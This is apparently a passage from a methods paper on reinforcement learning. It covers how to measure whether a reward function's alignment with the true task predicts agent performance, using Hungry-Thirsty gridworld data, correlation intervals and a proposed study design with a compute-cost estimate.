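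The Hungry-Thirsty results of Muslimani and colleagues show how low reliability can be. Among the 12 rewards that trained working policies, the variance between the rewards' average scores was about 53, while the variance between runs on the same reward was about 1,700. A single run per reward, with a randomly chosen algorithm and settings, would have had a reliability of about 0.03. Ten runs per reward would have given about 0.23, and the study's 540 gave about 0.94, if the runs were independent. Using the same algorithm and settings for every reward would remove some of this noise, but the results would then apply only to that algorithm and those settings.

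### Which rewards to compare

A study can get a high correlation by including terrible rewards. Adding the five failing Hungry-Thirsty rewards to the other 12 raises the reliability of a single run from 0.03 to about 0.21, because the differences between rewards become much larger. The correlation with alignment will usually rise for the same reason. If it is 0.3 among the rewards a competent designer might consider, it becomes about 0.69 in a study whose rewards vary three times as widely in alignment, assuming the same straight-line relationship and the same scatter around it.

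Both figures are correct, but the 0.69 correlation shows only that alignment can identify a very bad reward. To show whether alignment can help choose between two reasonable rewards, researchers should test rewards across the whole range of quality and also report the correlation among those that work. Leaving out every bad reward would create the opposite bias.

Copies of the same reward make a study look larger than it is. The 5,196 rewards in Booth and colleagues' experiment include 36 of the form [x, x, y, y] with y above x. With the same discount factor, all 36 rank Hungry-Thirsty episodes of equal length as the true reward does. The 12 pairs in the later user study contain 17 different rewards, not 24, and two of the failing rewards appear in four pairs each. Three of the working rewards, [−3.75, 0, −3, 5], [−3.7, 0, −3.1, 5.1] and [−3.6, 0, −3.1, 5.4], are almost the same after rescaling.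 Researchers can find copies by rescaling all rewards to a common range. Copies are still useful for measuring the effect of scale, as long as nobody counts them as new evidence about alignment.

The number of independent rewards limits how precisely a study can estimate a correlation. The usual method converts the correlation r into

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n rewards. For an observed correlation of 0.5, z is 0.549. With 10 rewards, the standard error is 0.378, so the 95% interval for z runs from −0.19 to 1.29. Converted back, the interval for the correlation is −0.19 to 0.86. The data would be compatible with a weak negative relationship or a very strong positive one.

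With 54 rewards, the interval is 0.27 to 0.68. But the 54 Hungry-Thirsty rewards that Muslimani and colleagues used to test sample sizes were not all independent, because the 23 they added to the original 31 included linear transformations of other rewards. With only the original 31, the interval would be 0.18 to 0.73.

When the number of training runs is fixed, testing more rewards is usually better than repeating each one many times. The table continues the measurement-error example, in which the true correlation is 0.8 and the alignment score has a reliability of 0.7. It assumes that performance has a reliability of 0.6 with four runs per reward and that the study has 120 runs in total.

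| Rewards | Runs per reward | Expected correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 0.61 | −0.04 to 0.89 |
| 30 | 4 | 0.52 | 0.19 to 0.74 |
| 120 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.18 to 0.50 |

Testing 120 rewards once each gives the narrowest interval for the correlation, but noise more than halves the estimate at its centre. To correct for the noise, researchers need to know how reliable the results are, so they should repeat training for at least some rewards. Tuning also increases the compute needed for each additional reward.

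Rewards differ in more than alignment, so even a precise correlation between alignment and performance wouldn't prove that one caused the other. For example, the perfectly aligned reward [0, 0, 1, 1] is sparse, while many less aligned alternatives are dense. If well-aligned rewards tend to be sparse, they will be harder to learn from, and alignment will look less useful than it is. Comparing a reward with a correctly shaped copy of itself separates the effect of sparsity from the effect of alignment.

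### A study design

A study in Hungry-Thirsty could deal with these problems as follows.

1. **Choose the rewards.** The researchers collect weights from people, language models and random draws, rescale them all and remove near-copies. They score the rest on a preliminary set of trajectories and choose 60 that span the alignment range, with plenty near the top. They also make shaped copies of 20 of them, for a total of 80.
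2. **Score their alignment again.** People compare new pairs of trajectories from every layout, recorded from agents trained on rewards outside the study. The new scores are needed because some rewards will have got their places through lucky or unlucky preliminary scores. A second group labels some of the pairs again to measure reliability.
3. **Tune every reward equally.** For each reward, the researchers try ten combinations of hyperparameters with DDQN, PPO and A2C, using three seeds per combination. They keep the discount factor fixed and choose the combination with the best task metric.
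4. **Measure performance with new seeds.** They train ten more agents per reward and algorithm with the chosen settings. The main result is the number of steps without hunger over many test episodes, using the last version of each agent. The area under the learning curve is a secondary result.
5. **Calculate the correlations separately.** They report the correlation between alignment and performance for each algorithm, first for all 60 original rewards and then for those that trained working policies. They use the 20 shaped copies only to measure how much shaping helps at the same level of alignment.
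6. **Resample the rewards as well as the seeds.** They draw 60 rewards at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. For each one, they draw ten of its final training runs in the same way and recalculate the correlation. The middle 95% of several thousand repeats gives an interval. Resampling only the seeds would show how uncertain the result is for these particular 60 rewards, whereas resampling both shows how much it might change with another set. The researchers can resample the labelled pairs too, using the same draw for every reward.

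Each reward needs 30 tuning runs and ten final runs per algorithm, so a study of 80 rewards and three algorithms needs 80 × 3 × 40 = 9,600 runs. At the 3 to 11 minutes per agent that Booth and colleagues reported for neural-network algorithms on the 6 by 6 grid, this would take 20 to 73 days on one machine, or a few days on a small cluster. In Gran Turismo, where a full training run takes about ten days, the same design would take more than 260 years on one set of equipment. Researchers working on tasks that slow would have to cut the tuning and repeated runs heavily, and keep as many independent rewards as they could.
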